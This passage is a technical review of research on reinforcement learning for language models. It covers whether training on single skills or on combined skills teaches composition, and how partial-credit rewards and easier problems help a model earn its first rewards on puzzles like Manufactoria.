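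Yuan and colleagues show three models' answers to this problem. A model trained only with RFT wrongly treated func_14 as the case-changing function, applied that to "htoek", and stopped at "hToEk". After RL on single functions, the model removed the vowels and changed the case but skipped the doubling, and answered "hTk".

After RL on two-function problems, the model got the right answer, but inefficiently. It first applied func_14 to "htoek" instead of "htk", then went back and repeated the correct steps several times.

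### What each kind of training achieved

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single-function test problems to about 90%, but hardly any of this carried over to combinations.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| RL on two-function problems | about 64% | about 30% | about 15% |
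| RFT on two-function problems | about 15% | at most 2.6% | well below 15% |

A run that mixed single-function and two-function problems equally also generalised to deeper nesting.

Mistakes within individual functions can't explain why single-function training failed. If a model applied each function correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and chained them properly, it would solve about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems.

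After RL on two-function problems, each additional function roughly halved the model's accuracy. One would expect a similar decline from a model that can handle nesting but sometimes gets a step wrong. The intermediate strings can also be much longer than the three to ten letters the model practised on in the first stage. For example, doubling every character and then appending a mirror image turns ten letters into 40.

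The errors fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort answers to three-function problems by what went wrong. More than half of the base model's answers ignored the nesting, for instance by dealing with only one function, and more than 35% misread how the functions fitted together. The results were similar after RL on single functions and after RFT on two-function problems.

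After RL on two-function problems, no answers ignored the nesting and 28% were correct. The most common error, at 55%, was now a mistake within a single function. Part of this shift comes from how errors were classified, because an answer counts as a single-function mistake only if it handles the nesting correctly. The base model may have made just as many of these mistakes in answers that also mishandled the nesting.

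### Why RL on single functions was not enough

The reward gap can explain this result. A single-function problem has nothing to combine, so the model does not need to handle nesting and earns no extra reward for being able to. RL can still make the single steps more accurate, but single steps were not what held the model back.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model that had already been trained on combinations. They used 24 of the same functions and added more varied ways of passing results from one step to another. After SFT on worked three-step solutions, their model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. From there, 300 steps of RL on single functions raised accuracy to 14.8%, while 300 steps of RL on three-step combinations raised it to 42.6%. So RL on single functions can help a model that has already seen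 combinations, presumably by making each step more reliable, but it helps much less than RL on combinations.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the RL problems. Adding combinations that used these functions largely restored the model's performance on deeper combinations, but adding the functions back as single-function problems did not restore it. Their theory gives the same expression for the push towards a step as the idealised model of RL.

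### Why RFT failed on the same problems

A missing reward gap can't explain why RFT failed, because RFT used the same two-function problems as the successful RL run. In the idealised model, RFT should have worked well. Suppose that 10% of attempts handle the nesting and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. RFT trains on the successful attempts, and about 64% of those handle the nesting.

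Outdated examples can't explain the failure either, because Yuan and colleagues repeated RFT over several rounds and collected new answers from the latest model each time. RFT may even have made the model slightly worse on three-function problems. With RFT, its accuracy on them never passed 2.6%, and Yuan and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 5% in one place and near zero in another.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, suggest an explanation based on a related experiment. They trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, so that a program could check every step. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The RFT model tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

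Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods use the attempts. RFT imitates every successful attempt in full, including any bad steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO instead makes a bad step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts at a problem than in successful ones.

RFT may instead have taught the model to combine the training functions, but not in a way that carried over to the held-out ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with SFT on questions that combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. Accuracy was 90% on familiar question patterns and 18% on patterns with new relations. Measuring accuracy on the training functions after each round of RFT would help to separate the two explanations.

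### Whether combining functions was a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a new way of reasoning that lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't by systematically combining abilities it already has. But they report that the base model solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems before RL.

Some of these successes may not have involved combining functions, because several of the functions often leave a string unchanged. For example, reversing the order of the words does nothing to a single word, and removing repeated letters does nothing to "htk". In these cases, a model can ignore the function and still give the right answer.

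Pass@k gives a stricter test of what the model could do before training. Yuan and colleagues compared the base model with the one trained on a mixture of single-function and two-function problems. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, the lead widened. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The model trained only on single functions stayed close to the base model at almost every nesting depth.

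Yuan and colleagues say these results support their objection to the earlier studies. They add that a benchmark mixing easy and hard problems can hide gains on the hard ones.

The RL model's lead over the base model can widen with more attempts even if the base model already had rare solutions to sharpen. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The gap in success rates is 1 percentage point with one attempt, 63 points with a hundred, and practically zero with a million. Over the first hundred attempts, this looks just like learning something new. Yuan and colleagues accept that any reasonable model would solve everything with unlimited attempts, and treat about 1,000 attempts as a practical limit. By that standard, the gains on two-function problems can fairly be called sharpening, but RL also brought many five-function problems within practical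 reach.

RL might also have removed a bad habit instead of teaching a skill. The first stage trained the model on 116,000 answers that each dealt with one function and stopped, and the model later made many of its errors by doing the same. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code before this training. To check, one could put the functions' code back into the prompt and see whether the base model can then handle nesting. Kong and colleagues' results make it unlikely that this habit is the whole explanation. All of their SFT examples had three steps, so the model had no reason to stop after one, yet RL on combinations still raised its four-step accuracy from under 5% to over 40%.

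### When the combinations are too long to reach

Training on combinations works only if the model sometimes gets one right. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small six-layer network on problems with one or two of Yuan and colleagues' functions, then applied RL to problems with five. The network never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward.

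They then had the network solve five-function problems one function at a time, feeding each output into the next function, and used the results as examples for a short stage of SFT. Although only 77% of these examples were correct, the network improved steadily during RL after this warm-up. Without the warm-up, it still made no progress in RL, even with twice the sampling budget.

The five-function problems required combination at least as much as the two-function ones did, so they already gave the model an incentive to combine steps. Shin and colleagues still needed a way for the model to get its first correct answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the two-function problems were easy enough for the model to get some right, and what it learned then carried over to three and four functions.

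### From strings to number puzzles

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice with strings would help on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using given numbers and basic arithmetic. For example, it could make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by answering 95 + 18 − 14. The simplest problems have two numbers. Some of the models had learned Countdown's atomic skills through RFT in the first stage, but none received any RL on Countdown.

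| Countdown skills taught in the first stage | RL on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No | Single functions and pairs | Fails completely |
| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions only | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | about 35% |

With four numbers, the model that had both the Countdown skills and RL on pairs reached about 6%, and the others stayed near zero.

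RL on strings did not teach a model what it didn't know about Countdown, but it doubled accuracy when the model already had that knowledge. In the control run, which trained on single functions, accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so RL on strings in general explains little of the gain. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that RL produced a combined skill only if SFT had first taught each of its parts.

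It's less clear what carried over. A nested string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, whereas in Countdown the model must find a suitable combination itself. The shared skill may be as general as working through several steps without stopping early. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems. The two are hard to separate in the string task because each extra function usually makes a problem both longer and more deeply nested.

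Countdown can separate the effect of length from the effect of structure, because expressions of the same length can have different structures. Park and colleagues applied RL to Countdown and found that models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. The models remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Length alone therefore does not determine how hard an expression is to learn.

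### Does training have to reward combinations?

After comparing two earlier studies, Yuan and colleagues conjectured that a model needs an explicit incentive to combine steps. In one study, RL on single skills did not lead the model to combine them, while in the other, a different method did. Their own experiments support the conjecture for string functions.

*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the successful method, which is also the best counterexample to a general version of the claim. They used SFT on single tasks only, but in some examples they put random letters where the working for an earlier step would go. This taught the model to start its reasoning after other text. At test time, they added a tag to make it begin each new piece of working.

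On problems that combined finding the next letter of the alphabet with a multiplication, the change of format raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 3.6% with ordinary SFT to 96.3%. It added only about 2 points on two other combinations, because ordinary SFT on the single tasks already reached 61% and 72%. These models had received no reward for combining tasks.

An explicit incentive is therefore not always necessary. But Yin and colleagues supplied part of the skill, since they knew how many steps each problem needed and prompted the model to begin each one. When they later used RFT on a small number of combined problems, one of their Llama 2-7B models improved from 16% to 72% on the same letter-and-multiplication task, so RFT can also teach combination from a suitable starting point. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that RL on single steps is unlikely to teach a model to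 combine them if nothing else in its training or prompt gets it to do so.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment used one model on an invented task, which is enough to show that RL can extend what a model can solve in a thousand attempts. The result is more convincing because the model was Llama, and Llama models gain little from random rewards. But the experiment can't show how often RL does this in ordinary training, where researchers rarely know which atomic skills a model has or where one step ends and the next begins.

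Results on other tasks are mixed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that RL on single operations does not reliably carry over to combined ones. In *Select and Improve*, however, even RL on chained arithmetic problems did not help unless the earlier SFT had included some short chains.

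## Data structures, chained problems and simulations: does the result on combining skills hold?

Yuan and colleagues found in experiments with string functions that RL on pairs of functions taught a model to handle longer combinations, while RL on single functions did not. The closest repeat of this experiment on other tasks is *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), in which Yu He and colleagues had models work with data structures, the standard ways programs store information.

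### Single operations against sequences

The simplest of these structures is the array, a numbered list. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which makes [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which makes [2, 4, 3] and then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model earns a reward of 1 only if the final array is right. He and colleagues used similar problems for search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters, which arrange their contents by more complicated rules.

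Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on single operations in one run and on sequences in another. Each run made 30 updates, with 128 problems per update and five attempts per problem. The training problems had structures of 5 to 10 elements and sequences of 5 to 10 operations, while the test problems had up to 30 of each.

The sequences came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest cont
 only insertions, and the next level mixes insertions with deletions. At the hardest level, the model builds a segment tree. It repeatedly splits an array in half until each piece is a single number, then merges summaries of the pieces back together. Each merge needs two results that the model may have worked out far apart, whereas a step in an ordinary sequence needs only the latest state.

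Training on single operations made single operations more accurate but helped only slightly with sequences of insertions, and little or not at all with mixed sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved accuracy on sequences and worked about as well for single operations as training on them directly. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on mixed sequences. On segment trees, the accuracy of the model trained on single skills fell to almost zero as the arrays grew, although every model nearly always got the single skills right. The model trained on whole trees did much better, but its accuracy also dropped steeply with array size.

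The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a sequence problem contains several operations and so gives more practice per update. But this extra practice didn't make single operations noticeably more accurate, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. On segment trees, single-skill training did so little partly because the model nearly always succeeded, so most of its groups of attempts must have been zero-advantage groups.

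Sequence training did not make up for missing skills. A k-d tree is like a search tree for points in a plane, but building one also requires splitting the points along a chosen coordinate. Training directly on k-d trees helped much more than training on ordinary search trees, which helped only slightly.

He and colleagues also ran a pilot on tool calling, where the model answers a request by writing calls to functions. They trained on either 300 requests that needed one call or 300 that needed several, and found the same asymmetry. This is weaker evidence about combining skills, because many of the calls are independent, as when the model looks up the weather in several cities. Single-call training also rewards the model for stopping after one call, since a second call would make the answer wrong, and that habit alone could produce the asymmetry.

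### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

He and colleagues give two reasons why accurate single steps may not produce accurate sequences. One is that errors compound. In their extreme example, a model inserts the numbers 1 to T into a list in order and makes a mistake only at the last insertion. If T is 20, the model gets 95% of the single operations right but fails every sequence.

The other reason is that a sequence leads the model into states that single-operation training rarely includes. Let q(c) be the share of single-operation training problems that present situation c, and let μₜ(c) be the probability of meeting that situation at step t of a sequence that has gone well so far. If the model's error rate in a given situation is the same in both settings, then

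probability that the sequence fails ≤ C × error rate on single operations

where C is the largest value, over all situations, of [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c). If single-operation training has exactly the same mix of situations as the sequences, C equals T, the number of steps. If one situation is ten times rarer in training than in the sequences, C is at least 10T. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the bound rises from 20% to 200%, which guarantees nothing.

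The bound fails altogether for segment trees. While building one, the model often has to choose among several possible next steps. Single-skill problems never require this choice, so accuracy on them cannot bound how often the model chooses wrongly.

It is easier to infer performance on single operations from performance on sequences than the other way around. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the result, a model that gets 95% of sequences right must get at least 95% of first operations right. It must therefore be good at single operations, at least in situations like those at the start of a sequence.

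This account explains why single-step training can fail, but not what sequence training teaches. The model may learn to track a changing state, or it may just become more accurate in situations it had rarely encountered.

### Mathematics problems that need each other's answers

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining existing problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The solutions are 5 and 2, so the sum is 7. The second problem is to simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9). In the joined problem, X is the first answer, Y replaces the 1 in (5p + 1), and Y is given as 6 less than X.

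The final answer is still 16p − 31, so no one has to write a new answer key. But a model that finds only the solution n = 5 will set X to 5 and Y to −1 and get 16p − 35, so the outcome reward now depends on the first problem as well. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate one, and the share of correct intermediate answers rose steadily during training. The outcome reward works almost like a process reward for the intermediate answer, without anyone having to check the steps.

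They trained four Qwen3 base models on two-part chains and tested them on chains of three.

| Model size | Accuracy after RL on ordinary problems | Accuracy after RL on two-part chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on chained problems also helped on ordinary tests. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% over six benchmarks after RL on chains and 28.1% after RL on the original problems. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7% after RL on chains and 29.2% after RL on the original problems, but part of that gap comes from a weak comparison run, which scored well below the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems.

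Two control runs suggest that the link between the problems matters. When the researchers put the same pairs of problems side by side without linking them, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged only 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the first answer, it averaged 28.0%, about the same as with ordinary problems.

Chaining also makes use of problems that have become too easy. During ordinary RL on the 12,000 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model soon solved more than half of them on every attempt, and later about three-quarters. Xu and colleagues took 7,200 such problems and continued training from a partly trained model that averaged 22.2%. Ordinary RL, with up to 32 attempts per problem to find a wrong answer, raised the average to 22.6%. Chains built from the same problems raised it to 24.9% with eight attempts each. Some of the benefit of chaining may therefore come simply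 from making problems hard enough to give a training signal.

Training on three-part chains from the start gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on two-part chains, so longer chains are not always better. Training on single problems, then two-part chains, then three-part chains gave 36.4%, although this also involved more training.

### Simulation skills that combined and mathematics skills that did not

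Training on separate skills was enough in a set of programming tasks called BouncingSim, so models do not always need practice on combinations. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. A program earned the reward only if it gave the right positions in every test. Each training problem had one of six complications, such as a rotating box, a moving box, gravity or several balls, with 1,000 problems for each.

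After about 200 updates with almost no reward, the model suddenly began to solve around 70% of the training problems. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, such as a box that both rotates and moves. It had solved almost none of these before RL, and no training problem had contained such a combination.

A few months earlier, an overlapping group had found much weaker transfer in mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of skills, using separate problems for each skill, then tested it on problems that needed both. The model improved strongly on the separate skills but in almost every case failed to combine them.

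They had chosen test problems that the model could not solve by applying one skill and then the other. In one example, the model is trained separately to find the highest common factor of two integers and to find the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The algebra is not especially long, but the model has to use factorising to find a common factor, which neither set of training problems shows.

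Sun and colleagues say the difference arises because the programs combine structurally, whereas the mathematics requires a new strategy. A simulation moves forward in small time steps, so a model that has learned one piece of code to move the box at each step and another to rotate it can often put both in the same loop.

Even the single-complication problems require a model to combine several skills. For a ball in a rotating box, it must write a program that moves the ball and the walls, detects collisions and calculates the bounce. Training therefore already rewarded combining skills, so adding a second complication may introduce little that is new. The two experiments also used different models and amounts of data, so the type of combination may not explain the whole difference in results.

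Even in BouncingSim, accuracy on single complications fell to between 15% and 50% at medium difficulty and to single digits on hard problems. Accuracy stayed close to zero on scenes that called for a different approach, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats perfectly. OMEGA's tests of unfamiliar strategies gave similarly poor results.

### Practice on chains can fail too

In *Select and Improve* (June 2026), training on combinations was not enough either. The tasks use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In a chained problem, the answer to each part becomes an input to the next.

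The researchers used SFT to train two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Both learned to solve individual problems, but only one also trained on some two-part chains. The researchers then trained both versions with RL on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all.

The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the string-function result. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues started RL with two-function problems, while here RL started with three-part chains and two-part chains appeared only in the SFT data. Starting RL with two-part chains would show whether the SFT examples are necessary or whether the first step was too large.

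The problem may not have been a complete absence of reward, because even blind guessing would earn some. There are only 11 possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in 11 on average, and about 53% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer. GRPO would still update the model on those groups, but the updates would reinforce lucky guesses.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before RL begins, how well the model carries out each step separately and how often it produces a complete correct solution. In experiments with three small language models, some versions could do every step reliably but gained nothing from RL because they never solved a whole problem during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice on combining steps, they solved some problems, and RL then improved them substantially.

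This fits the string-function experiments, where RL on combinations also depended on some early successes. Qu stresses that the two measurements depend on the sampling budget and on how researchers divide a task into steps. A model might also solve a problem without using those steps.

### Better steps or better combining

Many of these gains could also be explained by the model becoming more reliable at each step, without learning to combine skills. If a task has eight steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it completes the task about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Raising accuracy on each step to 90% raises the completion rate to 43%, which could look as if the model had learned a complex task.

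Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented systems of symbols, each with its own rules. In one, a state consists of three letters, and the model adds two states letter by letter, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A. For example, (A, C, Z) plus (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 updates, using only single additions and similar one-step problems, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

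Training on single steps helped with longer expressions. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, it could afterwards solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average accuracy on these was about 60%. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the model's accuracies on the individual steps of each problem. This product correlated with its accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

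They regard the newly solvable problems as a new capability, but some would count as sharpening by the 1,000-attempt standard that Yuan and colleagues use. A model with 30% accuracy per step has about a 0.24% chance of solving a five-step problem in one attempt. It would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time.

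These results are compatible with the failures of single-step training elsewhere. An expression with several additions looks like ordinary arithmetic, which an instruction-trained model can already work through from left to right. If the model can already combine the steps, it only has to get better at each one. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single steps that they had been good at before.

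A correlation is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because it would be perfect even if a model's accuracy on whole problems were always half the accuracy predicted from its steps. We have to compare the predicted and actual accuracies. With string functions, the model trained on single functions fell far short of the predicted accuracy.

*Select and Improve* reports an even larger shortfall. One of its models learned through SFT to find an unknown number by undoing operations in reverse order. It solved nearly all such problems with two to five steps, but only 39% of those with six to nine. If its accuracy on the short problems was 98% and errors at each step were independent, it would have solved about 96% of the longer ones. RL on the short problems lowered accuracy on the longer ones from 39% to 26%, while RL on the longer ones raised it to 96%. The model had to learn to keep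 going for longer rather than to combine different skills, but more accurate single steps couldn't have closed the gap.

The data-structure results are harder to interpret because small errors compound in long tasks. Building a segment tree for 30 numbers takes 147 applications of the single skills. A model that gets each one right 98% of the time would build the whole tree correctly only 5% of the time, while a model at 99.5% would succeed 48% of the time. Two models can therefore look equally good on single skills and perform very differently on the tree, even if neither is better at combining skills. Measuring each step's accuracy on the states that arise in real sequences, rather than on separate problems, would better show whether one model is better at combining.

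The same caution applies to three-part mathematics chains. If the parts succeed independently, the success rate on each part only has to rise from about 74% to 89% for the rate on the whole chain to rise from 40% to 69%. The control runs with unlinked problems and supplied answers are better evidence that the chains taught something about connecting steps, though their results come from ordinary tests.

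Comparing tasks with the same number of steps avoids much of this difficulty. The Countdown puzzles of Park and colleagues allow this, because every expression with four numbers has three operations, whatever its shape. After RL on puzzles with three and four numbers, the researchers measured how often each shape of expression was correct when a model used it. For expressions whose last calculation is a division, the averages were:

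| Numbers on each side of the division | Example | 1.5-billion model | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | (a + b) ÷ (c − d) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three and one | (a × b − c) ÷ d | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | a ÷ (b − c ÷ d) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

If only the accuracy of single operations mattered, these shapes should be about equally hard. Park and colleagues suggest that the last shape is difficult because the model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing a before it has worked out the divisor. Models trained with SFT learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

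They also removed one three-number shape, a ÷ b + c, from the training set, along with every four-number shape built from it. The model still learned to use these shapes correctly, starting with the three-number one. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve. RL had therefore taught the model when a shape would work, through practice only on other shapes of the same length.

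## Puzzle programs the model never solved: getting a first reward

RL can only start to improve a model on a hard task once the model gets something right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model couldn't do the task at all, so every group of attempts was a zero-advantage group.

Even when a run goes well overall, the model can fail to earn a reward on individual problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 training problems, with eight attempts at a time, and found that many went for long stretches without a correct attempt. Weaker models wasted more problems in this way.

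Sun and colleagues, who also ran the bouncing-ball experiment, tested whether a different reward could get a model past this point. They needed problems on which its success rate clearly started at zero, so they created new ones.

### A language no model had seen

Manufactoria is a Flash game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours such as blue, red, red (BRR for short). A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end. The factory accepts robots that reach the exit and rejects those that hit a dead end or get stuck in a loop.

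Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text-based programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so the model couldn't have seen either during pretraining. Their main experiment uses the HAS family of puzzles, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain run of colours. There are 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts.

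One of its failed programs was meant to find BRRR. It compares badly with a program that the model wrote for the same puzzle after successful RL:

| Matched so far | Next colour | Program before RL | Program after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red | Rejects | Keeps looking |
| B | Blue | Rejects | Treats this blue as a new start |
| BR | Blue | Rejects | Treats this blue as a new start |
| BRR | Blue | Rejects | Treats this blue as a new start |

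On the tape BBRRR, the earlier program matches the first blue, then rejects the robot because the next colour is blue instead of red, even though the last four colours are correct. At best it recognises tapes that begin with BRRR. It also omits the keyword that marks each part as a puller, so it may not run.

But the model's explanation already included a sound method, which was to track how much of the pattern had appeared so far. Programmers call this a finite-state machine, and the model's training data surely covered it. The model couldn't turn the idea into a correct program in an unfamiliar language, which is a smaller gap than one might infer from 128 failures.

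### Three ways to score the same programs

A computer checks each program on several test tapes, so the reward can be defined in more than one way. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards, using 48 puzzles per training step and 16 attempts at each puzzle.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
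| The share of tests passed, then a switch to 1 or 0 | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a steep rise to nearly 100% |

The model trained with the switch also solved the 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for when a network abruptly learns the general solution long after it seemed to have stopped improving. They saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer.

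Partial credit works as a start because it can give different rewards to programs that all earn 0 under pass/fail scoring. Suppose a puzzle has ten test tapes. Five contain BRRR, one of them at the start, and five don't. A program that rejects every tape passes five tests, and a program that checks only the start passes six. Both fail the puzzle, but partial credit gives them 0.5 and 0.6, so RL can make checking for BRRR more common before the model has written a correct program.

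The next improvement can lower the score, though. To search the whole tape, a program must handle matches that break off halfway. If it waits for the next colour in the pattern, it will wrongly accept tapes like BRBRR, where the colours appear in the right order but not side by side. If all five tapes without the pattern are of this sort, the program passes only five tests, one fewer than the cruder program. Partial credit then discourages the model from searching the whole tape, which is what it needs to learn.

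Partial credit also keeps rewarding incomplete solutions after the model has found a complete one. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass 50%. GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of about +1.42 and each program that passes 90% about +0.93, so those seven have a combined advantage more than four times that of the correct one. With pass/fail scoring, the correct program would get +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each.

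This would explain why the switch to pass/fail scoring helps, as long as correct programs occasionally appear. Each step has 768 attempts, so even if only one program in 10,000 were correct, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs. A much longer run with pass/fail scoring from the start might also have found one, since 128 failures on each puzzle don't prove that success was impossible.

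Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the rise come earlier. Saving correct answers and putting them back into later groups worked, but the final climb was slower. Telling the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue writing also worked, but training became less stable and the model often kept its wrong solution.

On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a full solution. The program has to put colours such as BR at the front of the tape, but painters can only add to the end. It can do this by painting a yellow marker (Y) followed by BR, moving the original colours one by one from the front to the back, and then removing the marker. For example, the tape RB becomes RBYBR, then BYBRR, then YBRRB and finally BRRB.

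A program that only paints BR at the end gives the right result for a tape that is empty or already reads BR, but for few others. There may be few programs between this one and the full solution that pass more tests, which could be why the partial score on these puzzles rose slightly and then stopped.

### Easier problems that teach the right habit

A model can also earn its first rewards on easier problems. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on 350 basic puzzles, such as accepting only the tape RBB, and then trained two versions of it separately. One version trained on 560 pattern-matching puzzles, such as accepting tapes made of one or more copies of BRB followed by any number of copies of RR. The other trained on 535 number-comparison puzzles, such as accepting any binary number of at least 27, with blue as 1 and red as 0. Both versions then moved on to the HAS puzzles.

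The two intermediate sets were about equally hard for the models Sun and colleagues had tested on them. But the version trained on pattern matching went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles, while the success rate of the version trained on comparing numbers stayed low. Pattern matching and HAS both require a program to track its progress through a sequence of colours, which comparing numbers does not.

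*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a similar result on a simpler task, where it is easier to see what the model learned. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from the centre, and must give the path from the centre to a named end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved stars with ten branches of length ten. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in easier stars and kept the ordinary pass/fail reward.

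| Easier stars in the mix | What is enough to solve them | Learned the ten-branch stars? |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches of length five | Trying two branches | No |
| Five branches of length two | Looking up one connection | No |
| Five branches of length five | Following a branch, going back and trying another | Yes |
| All three kinds | – | Yes |

After practice with two branches, the model often tried only two branches on the big stars, then stopped searching and answered. Trying more branches had earned no extra reward on the easy stars. The stars with five branches of length five required a proper search, and a model trained only on these solved about 65% of the ten-branch stars. So the model had learned most of the skill before the hard problems contributed anything.

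Prakash and Buvanesh also tested methods that are supposed to give credit for intermediate steps, and all of them failed. VinePPO, for example, scores each step by having the model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If it never does, every step scores zero. A Manufactoria program, in contrast, can earn credit without being fully correct, because it can pass some of its tests. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model to judge the steps in a related method, the scores were no longer all zero, but the trained model began to repeat the same characters or words and still solved nothing.

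Adding easier problems to training can hurt learning on hard ones when the two have little in common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems, with and without 256 easier ones. The easier problems sped up early gains, but progress on the hard problems then stopped at a lower level than without them. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one of the same difficulty slowed learning a lot. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems, which all share the same parameters. In their account, RL improves the model fastest on problems that already earn reward, and this can hold back progress on the others.

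They also tried to get first successes by making the model's choices more random. Its output became steadily more erratic, and it solved about as few hard problems as before.

### Partial credit in ordinary programming

Would partial credit also help on normal programming problems? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with pass/fail scoring on 3,521 training problems in the style of programming contests and job interviews. They used three base models and two RL methods, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run had 768 updates, and everything except the reward stayed the same. These are the results on 403 test problems:

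| Model and method | pass@1, pass/fail | pass@1, partial credit | pass@16, pass/fail | pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

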